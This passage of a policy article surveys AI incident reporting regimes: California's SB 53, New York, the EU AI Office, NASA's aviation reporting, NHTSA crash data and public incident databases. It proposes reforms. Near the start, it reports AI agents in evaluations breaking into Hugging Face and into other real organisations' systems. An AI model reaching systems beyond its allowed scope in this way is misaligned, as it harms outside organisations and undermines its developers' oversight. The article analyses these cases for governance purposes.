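Outside researchers also depend on the company's consent. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the Hugging Face intrusion, could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are among the first things a regulator would want to know.

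SB 53 lets California pass a report to certain bodies, but these do not include other developers or the organisations a model has harmed. Cal OES could presumably issue a general warning without handing over the report, but the law does not require it to.

A warning from one developer can prompt another to check its own systems, as happened over the summer. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the August hearing that the search found three cases in which someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet and Claude had got into a real organisation's systems. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search unless the office had alerted other developers.

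In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The department has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017 and has fined firms that broke its rules, so it has more practice than Cal OES in pursuing late or incomplete reports. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her staff said the new office would publish a report every year. It has no incident reports to publish yet, and the state's attorney general, rather than the new office, will bring cases for penalties.

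The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. After a theft of model weights, it could demand the provider's security records. If those proved insufficient, it could evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It could then ask the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission could fine a provider that refused. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they also have to promote AI in Europe and write guidance. There seems to be no public count of the serious incidents providers have reported to the Office.

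Most other countries have less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders, which matters because one model may serve customers in all 24 countries.

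### California's yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed the due date but no filing. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the job to the attorney general, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

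Cal OES has to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that removing a developer's name may not hide its identity. If the summary described an agent that broke into a company that hosts AI models, readers would recognise OpenAI. Cal OES could respond by making the description so vague that it no longer helped other developers avoid the same mistake.

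A summary that listed no incidents would be as hard to interpret as a developer filing no reports. Cal OES could make even a short summary more useful, without exposing trade secrets, by stating how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, how many it judged below the threshold, how long reviews took, and whether it warned anyone.

Cal OES's record on disaster reviews suggests that its AI reports may be late. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, quotes an assessment that Cal OES "has never completed after-action reports on time", and found its review of a 2021 oil spill still unfinished. Cal OES replied that the time needed depends on the scale and number of the reviews. A delay of several years would matter more for AI, because the model in the report might no longer be on sale.

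### What pilots tell NASA

Aviation has a much older way of collecting lessons from incidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

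Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender for details, and then remove names and other identifying facts. The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record a violation it learned about in another way.

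The system has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year. Analysts screen them all, process a minority in full for a public database, and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, though NASA can't order anyone to act. In a NASA study, Charles Billings and E. S. Cheaney (1981) examined 28,000 reports from the first five years and found problems in passing information between people in more than 70 per cent. Thousands of reports of misheard altitudes suggest a problem with how crews and controllers communicate that would look like one person's lapse in a single report.

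NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often something happens. People choose whether to file, and a pilot who has broken a rule in view of a controller has a particular reason to file. If the system receives 500 reports of one type of error, that error may have happened far more than 500 times.

### What carmakers tell the road safety agency

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names.

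The first release, covering about ten months, contained 392 crashes with driver assistance. Tesla reported 273 of them, Honda 90 and all the other manufacturers together 29. Tesla's system was not necessarily the most dangerous. Tesla had many cars using it, and those cars sent crash data back automatically, while a manufacturer without such a connection might hear of a crash only if the owner complained. NHTSA cautioned against comparing manufacturers because the data did not include miles driven. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, so readers could learn less from its reports.

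The reports still helped the agency find faults. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 after Waymo's driverless cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers, and Waymo later recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. Each collision was minor, so a regulator that waited for a serious injury would have missed the pattern.

Requiring companies to report did not guarantee honest reports. In October 2023 a Cruise driverless taxi struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The agency learned of it and later imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection.

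AI incident reports are likely to be distorted in the same way as Tesla's crash reports, since developers that monitor more closely find more incidents. Regulators could allow for this by collecting the number of hours that agents ran and the share of those hours that the developer monitored. They also need to mark changes in the reporting rules in their figures. In June 2025, for example, NHTSA relaxed its requirements for some less serious crashes, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily mean that cars became safer.

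### Public collections and the rising count

Without official data, most people who study AI incidents rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both depend heavily on the press. A fabricated video of a celebrity will produce dozens of articles, while a system that wrongly denies someone a loan may produce none, because the applicant never learns why the bank refused. Journalists also write more about famous companies, and editors who work mainly in English will miss events elsewhere.

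The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and Sidhu and colleagues describe its leaderboard, which encourages people to submit more. This improves coverage, but a few energetic volunteers can raise a year's total. The database also hosts several classification schemes, but none covers every record, so a researcher who counts incidents by cause may be counting only those that someone has classified.

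The *AI Index Report 2025* from Stanford University counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harmful event is to reach the database. It can therefore rise even as each use becomes safer. If use triples, the risk per use halves and the share of harmful events recorded doubles, the count triples while total harm rises by only half.

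The OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in February 2025. The criteria cover whether the AI system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it, whether people relied on the system too much or misused it, how independently it operated, and which groups were harmed, including children and businesses. If authorities in several countries used the same criteria, they could compare similar cases, but only those that people noticed and chose to report.

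These collections are better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how much occurs. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can break into an outside company's systems. An engineer can also search them for earlier failures in products like the one she is building. To find out whether harm is becoming more common, researchers would need regular surveys of a fixed sample of users or full records from services of known size.

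### Secrecy, publicity and punishment

Keeping reports secret hides unfixed weaknesses from attackers, protects victims' private conversations, and encourages companies to write more frankly because competitors can't read them. But critics told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53 doesn't give the public full visibility. People outside the government can't tell whether it acted on reports they can't see. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that observing real incidents can help settle both political and factual disagreements about AI. That can happen only if the people who disagree can see the evidence.

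The reasons for secrecy mostly weaken with time. A public account published a few months after the repair, with personal details and attack instructions removed, would give competitors and researchers most of what they need. Other developers may need to know sooner, so the authority could send them a technical warning that they must keep confidential. The authority would then need to set a fixed date for the public version, or the company concerned could argue for delay indefinitely.

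It is harder to decide whether the body that collects reports should also punish. NASA receives candid reports because a pilot risks little by sending one and may avoid a penalty. The same protection would suit an engineer at an AI developer who notices that a monitor has stopped working, but it suits the developer itself less well. A company that restarts a risky test after several warnings has made a business decision, and immunity would weaken the deterrent against it. Cruise's omission also shows that a company with a lot at stake may leave the worst fact out of its report unless someone can check the report and punish the company.

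Two channels would meet both needs better than one. An enforcing body would receive compulsory reports of serious events and could demand the records behind them. A separate body with no power to punish would take confidential reports of near misses from employees, remove identifying details, and publish patterns. SB 53 already divides some of this work between Cal OES, which collects reports, and the attorney general, who enforces the law. But Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, so a developer can't safely admit mistakes to it. Copying NASA would also be difficult in practice because aviation has hundreds of thousands of possible reporters, while only a few people may have witnessed a failure in one laboratory, and their employer could guess who had written.

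### What California and Congress may add

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026 and asked experts to consider independent audits and a shutoff for dangerous models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The state published the resulting proposals on 18 November, as described in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without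 human input.

The recommendations revive part of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required companies to have annual audits and maintain a way to shut down their models. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes supporters including LawAI's Charlie Bullock, who praised the detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. The article draws on material from the governor's office and quotes no critics, so it is not evidence of consensus.

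One objection is that detailed rules will go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued in October that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but a weaker reason to let each developer choose its own standard, since a state agency can revise a baseline more often than a legislature can amend a law. A baseline for "all AI companies" could also burden small firms that only adapt someone else's model, unless the requirements rise with the risk.

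Others object to state regulation as such. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 as a member of Congress, told Mission Local that he did not regret doing so and that the federal government is the better place to regulate AI. Federal rules would spare companies from following 50 different state laws, but Congress has not passed any. California's supporters can reply that the state has had to act in the meantime.

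Shutdown is the strongest of the proposed powers and the easiest to misuse. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power to shut down systems that state officials deem dangerous. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a model without warning, but waiting for certainty may allow the harm to happen first. An order also could not recall copies of open-weight models. The power would work best against a model running on its developer's own servers, as in the July intrusion, when stopping one evaluation would have been enough. The law would need to specify who decides and on what evidence, let officials stop one use of a model without stopping all of them, and give the company a court hearing within days.

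More reports would also require more capacity to handle them. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would widen the definition of a reportable incident, and Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. If the legislature widens reporting without giving Cal OES the power to ask follow-up questions, the office will receive more of the short statements SB 53 now requires and will be no better able to check them.

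Congress has three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others.

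Evaluators inside a company could see alerts and logs as staff see them, without waiting for a report. They might have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations in July. But they may come to share the views of the staff they work with. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, limits how long each may stay at one site. AI companies could also tempt their evaluators with jobs at far higher salaries.

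Critics also fear that such rules would favour the largest developers. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called a similar plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". Congress could reduce that advantage by applying the rules only to models above a set level of capability and by paying the evaluators from public funds. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the states would have to handle incidents without them until the second half of 2028.
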